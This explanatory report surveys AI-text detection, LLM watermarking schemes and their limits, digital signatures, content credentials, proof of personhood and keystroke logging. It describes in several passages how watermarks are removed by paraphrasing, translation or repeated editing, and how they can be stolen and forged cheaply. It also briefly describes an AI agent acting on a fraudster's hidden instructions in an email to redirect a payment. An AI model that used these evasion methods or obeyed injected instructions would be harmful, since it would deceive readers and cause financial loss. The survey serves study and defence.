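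The limit follows from this definition. The texts that a detector flags form a set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Averaging this upper bound over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. The highest possible AUROC is 0.595 when TV is 0.1, 0.875 when it is 0.5, and 0.995 when it is 0.9.

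Experiments can establish how large TV is in practice, which the proof does not. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged almost no human ones, so TV for that mixture of texts must be about 0.97 or more. The limit therefore still allows detectors to work well on ordinary AI writing today. It would matter more if models began to write like people by default, or if somebody rewrote a text to make it more like human writing.

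Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to one sample at a time. Suppose the only difference between a model and a person is a habit that appears in 60% of the model's texts and 40% of the person's, so that TV is 0.2. A guess based on one text is right 60% of the time. With 25 independent texts from the same source, a guess based on whether most of them show the habit is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 texts, about 98%. Unless the two kinds of writing are identical, enough samples will separate them.

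A longer text helps for the same reason, although its sentences are not independent of one another. *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026), by Pangram, which sells AI detection software, similarly argues that even a powerful model is a single author making many choices in every text. This argument is most useful to a website checking an account with hundreds of reviews. It is less useful to a teacher, because a student may have used AI for only one essay, and it does not help a clerk with a single email.

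### What a flag is worth among 1,000 essays

Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 100 of the essays. A detector that catches 97% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones would flag 97 of the 100 AI essays and 9 of the 900 others. About one in twelve of its 106 flags would be wrong.

If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the detector catches 9.7 of them on average and wrongly flags 9.9 of the other 990, so about half of the flags are wrong. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 97 in both classes, but the prior odds of AI authorship are 1 to 9 in the first class and 1 to 99 in the second.

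At the 0.01% false-positive rate that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, the second class would get only about 0.1 wrong flags on average, and about one flag in a hundred would be wrong. So a school should find out which detector it has, which version, and how often it wrongly flags essays like those its students write. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent mistakes, a student who writes ten honest essays has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. A student whose natural style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly, so several flags are not independent evidence that a machine wrote the essays.

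Permitted uses of AI can lead to more flags on innocent students than the detector's mistakes do. Suppose 200 of the 900 innocent students in the first class used AI to polish their writing, as their school allows, and the detector flags a quarter of those essays. That adds 50 flags to the 97 correct ones and the 7 false alarms among the other 700 innocent students, so 57 of the 154 flagged students, or 37%, have broken no rule. A lower false-positive rate would barely change this, because the detector is right that the 50 polished essays show signs of AI. The teacher would still have to look at drafts or talk to the student to find out what the AI had done.

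## Marking machine-written text when it is produced

AI-text detectors have to infer from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. A company that runs a language model can make detection easier by having its software leave a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the word choices that a checker can look for later. The watermark is in the words themselves and adds no special characters, so it stays with the text when someone copies a passage into an email.

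### How a watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the watermarking scheme that is still the easiest to follow. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score that determines how likely it is to come next. Before the model picks a token, the watermarking software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a favoured group and an unfavoured one. A given key and previous token always produce the same groups, but the groups change with the previous token, so no word is favoured throughout a text.

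In the simplest version, the model can use only favoured tokens. This damages text in which the next word is fixed, because the rule will sometimes forbid "Obama" after "Barack". Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore preferred a gentler version that adds a constant to the scores of favoured tokens, which has most effect where the model has a real choice. A constant of 2 multiplies the odds of picking a favoured token over an unfavoured one by about 7.4. If "big" and "large" each have a 50% chance of coming next and only "large" is favoured, its chance rises to 88%. If "Obama" has a 99% chance and is not favoured, its chance falls only to about 93%, even if every alternative is favoured.

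Anyone with the key can check a text without running the model. The checker recreates the groups at each position, counts the favoured tokens and calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary and g is the number of favoured tokens found. Someone writing without the key would use γT favoured tokens on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation around that number. In a 200-word text with a quarter of the vocabulary favoured, counting each word as one token, chance would produce about 50 favoured words, give or take 6.1. If the checker finds 90, z is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5.

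The chance of such a count in unmarked text is negligible, about one in 1.5 billion by exact calculation. The bell-curve approximation behind z gives about one in 30 billion, but it is poor for such rare events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with a z above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about three in 100,000.

This rate is calculated from the random groups, whereas an ordinary detector's rate has to be measured on samples of human writing. A student who uses plain words because English is her second language is no more likely to use favoured tokens than a novelist. But the calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 20 times gets 20 favoured tokens from one draw, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated phrase only once.

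The mark is harder to detect in short texts because z grows with the square root of the length. If 45% of the tokens are favoured, as in the example, a text needs about 75 tokens for z to pass 4. A 40-word request to change bank details would contain 18 favoured words, where chance would give 10. Its z would be 2.9, and about one unmarked message in 200 would score at least that high by chance.

Predictable texts carry little signal at any length. In a test on news-like passages of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary favoured, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked texts at the threshold of 4. The texts they missed were typically predictable, such as passages the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word.

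### Google's SynthID-Text

Raising the scores of favoured words changes how often the model uses them, which can reduce the quality of the text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, is designed to avoid this. The model draws several candidates for the next word with their usual probabilities, and a knockout tournament selects one of them. In each round, a random-looking score for each candidate is computed from the secret key and the few preceding words, and the candidate with the higher score in each pair advances.

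The signal comes from each round favoring words with higher scores. Suppose there is one round, and each word scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. A word chosen without a tournament scores 1 half the time. The winner of a match between two different words scores 1 three quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both words do. If both candidates are the same word, the rate stays at one half. This happens often in predictable text, which is therefore a problem here too. The checker recalculates the scores and tests whether their average is too high to be chance.

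Every word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. In its summary of the work, Nature Asia calls this the non-distorting mode and describes another mode that slightly lowers quality to make the mark stronger. Google tested the non-distorting mode on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, giving some users watermarked answers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

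The live test is good evidence that the watermark doesn't bother users, though thumbs-up ratings are a rough measure of quality. The test did not measure how often Google could still detect the watermark after people edited the answers and used them elsewhere.

### Watermarks that only the key holder can find

A company uses only one key or a few, rather than averaging over all possible keys, so the same preceding words push the model towards the same choices each time. Someone who asks the same question thousands of times might notice. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed a stricter standard in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), under which no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, however many questions it sends.

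Their scheme waits until the model has made enough unpredictable choices, then combines that stretch of text with the key to determine the random numbers for the next choices. The same stretch will almost never occur twice, so the choices that follow look random. The guarantee depends on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) offers a practical scheme and a theoretical one, but only the theoretical one has a formal guarantee that the mark is undetectable.

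If outsiders can't detect a watermark, they can't confirm that it is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for one in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks. The published test repeatedly has a model write out a number and then choose one of four words, to see whether some numbers consistently push the choice in one direction. The test found SynthID-Text on a small open model, but ten versions of it found no watermark in Claude.

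That did not prove the watermark was missing. SynthID-Text skips marking when the same few words come up again, and a version that also counts the words of the question would skip the spot the test measures. Desyatirikov built such a version, and the test did not detect its watermark at all.

A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable 5.1's choices and almost none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift as large as Fable's. When Anthropic later marked the other two Claude models, one of them developed a shift of the same size, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. For now, customers mostly have to trust a company's claim that its text is marked.

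### Edited, paraphrased and translated text

In October 2026 OpenAI introduced a text watermark called textGrain. Its first author, Li Xiang, explains how it works in an interview with Fan Xiaoli (2026), published in Chinese as *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (roughly, "AI's words now carry a secret code"). Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely in a sentence about the weather. With half of the possible keys, the chance of "warm" rises to 70%, and with the other half it falls to 30%. The average across all keys is still 50%, and because no key fully determines the choice, the model's answers to a repeated question can still vary. OpenAI limits how much the watermark may reduce that variety.

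A weaker push leaves less signal per word. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. These figures assume a false-positive rate of 1%, hundreds of times higher than the rate Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics.

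Editing weakens detection more. According to Fan, replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. If the detector really does flag 1% of unmarked texts, finding the mark has a likelihood ratio of 92 for unedited text and 17 for text with a quarter of its words replaced, so it is still good evidence after heavy editing. Failing to find the mark favours an unmarked text by about 12 to 1 if nobody has edited the passage, but by only 1.2 to 1 if somebody has replaced a quarter of its words, which is very weak evidence.

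The French company Mistral reports better figures for its own method in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026. The method detected 91 to 95% of unedited marked texts of 256 tokens, with a target of one false positive in 1,000, and beat SynthID-Text and textGrain in the same test. Mistral ran the comparison itself.

Paraphrasing weakens a watermark without always destroying it. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that people and models tend to keep fragments of the original wording when they paraphrase. After people had thoroughly rewritten a text, a checker needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark. Translation leaves no fragments because it replaces every word. The Decoder (2024) reported that an earlier, unreleased OpenAI watermark withstood paraphrasing but not translation or rewriting by another model, and that OpenAI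 called getting round it "trivial". People who paste a model's answer unchanged are therefore much easier to catch than people who try to hide that they used one.

### Can any watermark survive a determined attacker?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text much worse.

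The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer as the original, and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. It also assumes that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into practically any other, and that the detector rarely flags text written without the key. After many acceptable changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers. Most good answers cannot carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would often flag text written without the key. The attacker can therefore probably remove the mark without the key, whatever scheme the company used.

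Rejecting the premise about false positives would not help, since nobody wants a detector that flags ordinary writing. Zhang and colleagues predicted that the premise about judging quality would become easier to meet as models improved, and it has. The premise about small changes is easier to doubt. Changing a good poem a few words at a time may never produce a different good poem, because every version in between could be worse than both.

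The attacker also needs an editing tool that doesn't add its own watermark. If that tool is as good as the marked model, the attacker could have used it to write the text. The result therefore matters most for attackers whose model can judge and edit well but can't write as well as the marked one. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three watermarks for language models and removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality.

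A watermark could still survive casual editing, but no watermarking scheme can guarantee that a well-equipped person's machine-written text will carry a mark.

### Forged watermarks

An attacker might also want to put a company's mark on text that its model never wrote. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported that they could learn enough about a watermark from a model's answers to forge or remove it. This cost them less than $50, and they succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. They attacked schemes that favour a group of words, like the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. An undetectable watermark should resist this method, because no one can see its pattern without the key.

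Even an undetectable watermark does not protect a text's meaning, because any mark that survives light editing also survives the insertion of the word "not". Someone could take a genuine answer from a company's model, change a few words to make it defamatory, and present the mark as proof that the model wrote all of it. A digital signature avoids this problem because it stops matching if anyone alters a single character.

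The mark in Claude's text contains nothing about the user, so a forger can't make it point to a particular person. An innocent person is at risk when a text already has her name on it. A student could hand in an essay that someone else has run through a model that marks its text, or that quotes a web page written by such a model, and her school might treat the mark as proof that she cheated.

A watermark can also point to the wrong company. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. Fable 5.2 already mistakes Kimi K3's style for Claude's, and an inherited trace could seem like hard evidence for a similar mistake.

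### Models that anyone can download

SynthID-Text, textGrain and the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues all work when software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Companies can add them without retraining a model, but the watermark is not part of the model's weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own computers can leave out the marking step.

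Some researchers have tried to build the watermark into a model's weights by training the model to imitate watermarked text. Gu and colleagues (2024) showed that this can work, but that further training on ordinary text removes the watermark. A fraudster who wants to write to an accounts clerk in her manager's style can therefore choose a capable model that leaves no watermark.

A missing watermark is no reason to trust a message. Ziv (2026), in the *Time* opinion piece *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that labels will create false confidence in whatever is marked as genuine. The equivalent mistake with text would be to assume that a person wrote any text that has no watermark.

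### Which companies watermark text in late 2026

Anthropic has the broadest watermarking policy documented on a company's own pages. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark is a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control the output's randomness.

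Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the company believed this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, wrote in 2026 that Google marks most of the text its models generate.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which it published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. According to Rijo, OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the European Union within weeks. Business customers who use its models through the programming interface can turn marking on in any region, but it is off by default. A student using ChatGPT in Paris may therefore get marked text while one in London does not.

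Information Age lists Meta and Microsoft alongside these three among the companies that have agreed to the EU's rules on marking. Signing is a promise to mark text, so it is weaker evidence of marking than a published list of marked models.

Few readers can check for these marks. Anthropic offers its detector to organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, and OpenAI offers its own to approved researchers and expert organisations. Each company's detector recognises only that company's mark, so a university checking for all of them would have to run several detectors, each of which would add its own false positives.

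The strength of a watermark depends on who chose the words, so editing and translation make a watermark result harder to interpret, as they do a detector's. A translation by Claude carries a full mark, while a text in which Claude corrected only the grammar probably carries too little signal to detect. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that companies whose press officers tidy up their own drafts with Claude could publish text with an AI signature. Anthropic says a mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

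### What the law requires for text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or that leave the user's text substantially unchanged. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, and that period has now ended. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

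The details are in a voluntary code of practice with about 190 signatories. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note on the first draft, describes a layered approach that combines watermarks with information attached to files. The final rules keep this approach, and the law firm Paul Weiss adds that companies that have not signed must justify their own methods to the authorities. Layering is harder for text than for images, because information attached to a document is lost when someone pastes its words into an email, leaving only the watermark. Very short text is exempt from marking. Providers must also forbid users to remove the watermark, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

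Under Article 50, people and organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the EU's list of such matters does not automatically include ordinary marketing or one-to-one messages to clients. A manager who uses a model to write her emails to the clerk would not normally have to tell him.

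China relies more on labels that readers can see. Its labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers of chatbots and AI writing services to put a notice in or beside the text and to record in each file's metadata that AI was involved. They encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. Social media platforms must check files for this record and warn readers when they find it. The rules also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels. A provider may supply text without the visible label if a user asks for it, but the provider must explain the user's own duty to label the text and must keep a record for at least six months.

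California's AI Transparency Act, which does not cover text, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to include hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. A 2025 amendment moved its starting date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's.

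## Signing messages and keeping a record of how a text was written

A watermark can link a text to the model that produced it, but it doesn't identify the sender. A digital signature is a code that someone makes with a secret key to show that she approved a particular text. It doesn't depend on style, so it works the same way whether she, an assistant or a language model wrote the text.

### How a digital signature works

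Suppose the accounts clerk's manager wants to sign her payment requests. Her software creates two matching keys, which are very large numbers. She keeps one secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who might need to check her messages.

When she signs a message, the software computes a hash, a fixed-length number derived from the whole text. Changing one digit of a bank account number produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash under the hashing methods now in general use. The software then combines the hash with the secret key to make a signature, which it sends with the message. The clerk's software hashes the text it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

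RSA, a widely used method, does this with remainders:

signature = hash^d mod n

hash = signature^e mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, d is the secret key, and n and e together are the public key. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a message whose hash is 5 has the signature 14, because 5^7 is 78,125, which leaves 14 when divided by 33. The clerk's software computes 14^3, which is 2,744 and leaves 5 when divided by 33, so the signature matches the hash. If a fraudster changes the account number and the new text has a hash of 12, the old signature still gives 5 and the check fails.

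To sign the altered text, he would need the secret 7. With numbers this small, he could find it by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. A real n typically has more than 600 digits, and no existing computer can split a well-chosen number of that size in a realistic amount of time.

A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved the exact text, but not who or what wrote it or whether she read it before signing. It covers only the signed text, so a signed note reading "please pay this today" stays valid if somebody sends it again next month. A payment request should therefore include the date, payee and amount in the part she signs.

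### Signed email

The clerk also needs to know whose key it is. The common schemes differ mainly in who holds the secret key and what they tie it to.

| Scheme | Usual holder of the secret key | What a valid result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM with DMARC | The mail domain's servers, or a mail company working for it | The domain's owner authorised this use of its name | Which person sent the message |
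| S/MIME | One person, with a certificate from an outside authority | The key certified for that email address approved the text | Whether somebody else was using the key |
| PGP | One person | The key that the reader has chosen to trust approved the text | Whether the key belongs to the person named |
| C2PA content credentials | The software or company that made the file | The file and its recorded history have not changed since signing | Whether the history is true and complete |

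Most email users rely on DKIM and DMARC without noticing them. Under DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the owner of the mail domain (the part of the address after the @) publishes the public key in the internet's directory of domain names. A related check, SPF, tests whether the message came from a server on the domain owner's list. On its own, either check can pass for a domain other than the one the reader sees in the "From" line.

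DMARC adds that link by requiring at least one of the two checks to pass for a domain that matches the visible one. The "relaxed" setting accepts a signature from mail.example.com on a message from example.com, while "strict" requires identical names. The domain's owner also publishes a request about what to do with messages that fail, such as rejecting them.

Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. The standard does not cover lookalike domains, misleading display names or the content of messages. A fraudster can register a domain one letter different from the company's, set up DMARC correctly and pass. A failed check doesn't prove forgery, because some authorised messages also fail.

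S/MIME and PGP tie a message to an individual's key. For S/MIME, a certificate authority checks that someone controls an email address and signs a statement linking that address to a public key. PGP leaves the checking to its users, who can vouch for one another's keys. The manager could also read her key's fingerprint, a short code derived from the key, to the clerk in person. That takes colleagues a minute and is probably better evidence than a certificate issued by a stranger.

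### Stolen keys and missing signatures

A thief who copies the manager's key can make signatures identical to hers. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it prevents copying, but malicious software on her unlocked computer may still be able to use the chip to sign messages. If she discovers the theft, she can have the certificate revoked, though she may then have to argue about which earlier messages were hers.

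An intruder who takes over an employee's email account can pass DMARC without stealing anything else, because the company's server signs the intruder's messages as it signs the employee's. The same is true of S/MIME if the mail service holds the employee's key and signs automatically.

Few people sign ordinary email with S/MIME or PGP, so a missing signature is rarely suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of impostors posing as a manager can sign with her key. If she signs 99% of her real requests, a valid signature is about 50 times as likely on a real request as on a fake one (99/2), and a missing signature is 98 times as likely on a fake one (98/1). If she signs only 30%, a valid signature is still 15 times as likely on a real request (30/2), but a missing one is only 1.4 times as likely on a fake one (98/70). A company gets most of the protection that signatures offer by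 signing every payment request and refusing unsigned ones.

### Attaching a history to a text

Content credentials are signed records of where a file came from and what happened to it. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a body hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how the software that makes or edits a file collects statements about it, called assertions, and wraps them in a claim that it signs. The assertions can record that somebody translated the file or that AI generated it. One of them holds a hash of the content, which lets software detect if somebody has moved the record to a different file.

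The signer is usually the software rather than a person. Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification removed the fields that identified people from the assertion metadata. A separate extension, CAWG, supports attribution to a creator, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Without such an extension, a credential on a contract may show which program produced the document but not which employee was using it.

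Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a valid record does not prove that the content is true, and that a reader's trust has to rest on the signer. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material look synthetic or the other way round. These attacks would easily mislead a reader who treats any mention of AI in a file's history as a sign of fakery.

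Plain text is the hardest case for these credentials because, unlike a PDF or a Word file, it has nowhere to hold hidden information. In January 2026 Young and colleagues still described secure records for text as limited to formats such as Office documents and PDFs, although C2PA had already added plain text in version 2.3. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods allowed in version 2.4. A web page can carry the record in its code, a source file can carry it in a comment, and text with neither option can carry it as invisible characters. Encypher wrote the text part of the standard and sells services based on it.

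Those characters are variation selectors, which normally pick between two ways of drawing the same symbol. There are 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte of data. A 3,000-byte record would therefore add 3,000 invisible characters to a 300-character email. They survive copying and pasting, but they sit at the end of the text, so copying only the first paragraph leaves them out. Retyping the text also removes them, and so could any program that strips unusual characters.

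According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, the specification reserves it for cases where no other method is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Both contribute to that standard. They suspect the scheme is being hurried partly because of the EU's duty to mark AI-generated text. They grant that the design tries to avoid disrupting search and display, the problem Unicode raised with an earlier proposal for invisible AI labels.

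Support is growing from a small base. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformity tests by 14 May 2026, less than a year after testing began, and more than 120 other companies were interested. These figures include products for images, video and sound, so probably far fewer sign plain text. C2PA also advises caution about any content without valid credentials. That may become sensible for news photographs, but nearly all genuine emails lack such credentials.

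C2PA's guidance warns that taking a screenshot of a file, or re-exporting it through a program that drops metadata, can remove its credentials. A watermark or a stored fingerprint of the content can sometimes make it possible to recover them, but a watermark is little help for a text as short as a payment request.

### Proving that a person is behind an account

A website may not need to know who its users are if it can be sure that each account belongs to a different human being. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defines proof of personhood in roughly these terms and adds that it should ideally not reveal which person holds the account. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed digital credentials for this purpose in *Personhood credentials* (2024) to counter deception by AI.

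The slides *Verifying Humanness* break the process into four steps. A person gives an issuer evidence that she is real, and the issuer gives her a credential. She later uses it to give a website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing it. The site checks the proof and lets her in.

Requiring a person to enrol for each account makes it hard to run a thousand fake reviewers, but it doesn't show who wrote a review. The account holder can paste in a chatbot's text or lend the account to somebody else. A fraudster who writes to the clerk is also a real person and could enrol too.

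The objections mostly concern enrolment and tracking. The best-known system, World, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb, and people can't change their irises as they would a stolen password. World announced in April 2026 that it had verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries, a figure that Proof of Talk describes as unaudited. Proof of Talk also says that, of the approaches it reviewed, only biometric enrolment has drawn sustained action from regulators. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, says the system would be a critical vulnerability if a hostile power got hold of it.

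Supporters reply that good cryptography lets a system check people without identifying them. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to develop that idea rigorously, using credentials from trusted authorities that can also carry attributes such as age. In a discussion reported in Biometric Update's *World ID talk deconstructs decentralized identity model for age of bots*, a World representative listed privacy and security among the project's principles. A critic in the same discussion worried about "latent surveillance", features of the technical standards that would let someone link a person's activities later, and wanted legal limits as well as careful design.

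A zero-knowledge proof also protects a user's identity only when she logs in. If a language model can recognise her writing, her first long post may still reveal who she is.

### Proving which agent is acting, and for whom

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, send messages and make purchases for people. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% have them use shared keys. If five agents use the same key, no one can tell from the key's log which one requested a payment.

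One remedy is a signed token that names both the person and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the agent's identity in such a scheme as distinct from the user's authority but inseparable from it. The token should also state what the agent may do, and each further handover should narrow that permission. If the manager lets her agent request payments of up to £5,000, the agent could let a second agent request up to £2,000, but not £10,000. Otsuka and colleagues found no practical, ready-to-use standard that lets a recipient check a chain of several handovers back to the person who started it.

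Even a perfect chain would show only who is acting and on whose authority. An agent with valid credentials can still follow hidden instructions in an email it reads. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore treats identity and reliability as needing separate evidence.

Payment schemes come closer to what the clerk needs. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which *Provable Authority* (2026) describes, the user signs a mandate that a hash ties to the contents of the transaction. *Provable Authority* proposes also checking, just before payment, whether the person or agent still has the authority and how much of the spending limit is left. The resulting permission works only once, which would stop a resent "please pay this today" from authorizing a second payment.

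### Records of the writing process

A signature is made when the text is finished, while draft histories and keystroke logs (records of each key press and its timing) record the writing as it happens. Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* that nobody can extract typing data from a finished document, so these records must already exist when a dispute starts.

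A draft history shows when each passage appeared and what the writer changed. If an essay grew over two weeks, with abandoned openings and rewritten paragraphs, its history is good evidence for a student accused of using AI, because such a history takes a lot of work to fake. Pasting in the whole essay at once looks worse, but the student may have written it in another program. People who write by hand or dictate leave no useful history.

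Keystroke logs give more detail. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded people answering questions unaided and then with a chatbot's help. In one group, 34 people retyped ChatGPT's answers, and in another, 90 put a chatbot's answers into their own words. Nobody could copy and paste. The researchers scored their detection software by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect detector.

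The best model for retyped text scored 91 on it, but only 76 on reworded text. Another model scored 87 on reworded text and 82 on retyped text. Results on unfamiliar data were much poorer. One model trained on two other collections of typing scored 72 on the chatbot experiments, but misclassified about 95% of one of the two kinds of writing. A school would have to test such software on its own students before using it.

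*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) used seven typing features and a far larger collection, with 4,971 writers. The method had an AUROC of 0.83, which is too low to support an accusation. Condrey works for a company in this field.

These tests mostly involved people with no reason to hide what they were doing. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) reports that somebody who retypes an AI draft can leave a timing record that looks like real composing. Mehta and colleagues also found that forged typing records made their detectors much worse, although training on forgeries recovered some of the loss. A keystroke log can therefore show that somebody typed the text without showing that she thought of it.

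The logs are also sensitive because they can identify the writer. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which about 100 key presses were enough to pick one person out of 1,000. Condrey rounds the timings to reduce this risk, and *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes proving that a writing session met certain rules without revealing the keystrokes. By the paper's own account, the method's weak point is text that mixes the writer's own work with AI passages, which is how many people now write.

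A certificate of human authorship is only as reliable as the checking behind it. The newsletter platform Substack lets writers add a "How I make this" statement about their process and any use of AI, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*. Nothing stops a writer from lying in it. Still, if she signs a statement that she used no AI, she can't easily deny making it, and she has something to lose if her drafts later contradict her.

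### The manager who signs without reading

Suppose the manager asks a language model to deal with her inbox. It drafts a message telling the clerk to send a supplier's payment to a new bank account. She glances at the subject line and clicks "send", and her mail program signs the message.

The message passes DMARC and its signature is valid. A comparison with her older emails may suggest that somebody else wrote it, an AI-text detector may flag it, and a keystroke log would show almost no typing. All of these results are correct, but none of them settles whether the clerk should pay.

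The supplier may really have changed banks, or the model may have taken the account number from a fraudster's email in the same inbox. The manager would have signed either draft, so a valid signature is equally probable in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1) and doesn't help tell them apart. Signs of machine writing don't help either. In the second case, the fraudster gets a genuine signature without stealing a key or imitating anyone's style.

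Her signature would be better evidence if signing required her to look at the facts that matter. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system that sends an agent's request to the user's registered device for approval. If her phone displayed only the payee, the amount and the words "new account", she would be more likely to notice the change than in a four-paragraph draft. She could still tap "approve" without thinking, especially if she received thirty requests a day, so the company would do better to require the extra step only for new accounts and large sums. Whether she must answer for a payment she approved unread depends on her employer's rules and the law, but the signature will at least make it hard for her to deny that the request came from her.

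## Spotting impostors, hijacked accounts and insiders

Few people digitally sign their email, so security teams have looked for other ways to tell whether a message comes from the person whose name is on it. One way is to learn how each employee normally writes and investigate messages that differ. Developers intended this mainly for hijacked accounts. An intruder with a manager's password sends from her real address, so his message to the accounts clerk passes DMARC, and the wording may be the only thing that looks wrong.

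### Building a profile of each employee

Stringhini and Thonnard's *That Ain't You* (2014) describes IdentityMailer, an early system that checks each email before it leaves the company. The system turns the email into a list of numbers. More than 500 of them describe the wording, such as how often the sender uses "although" or a semicolon, and whether she writes "don't" or "do not". Others record the day and hour, the websites the email links to and its recipients.

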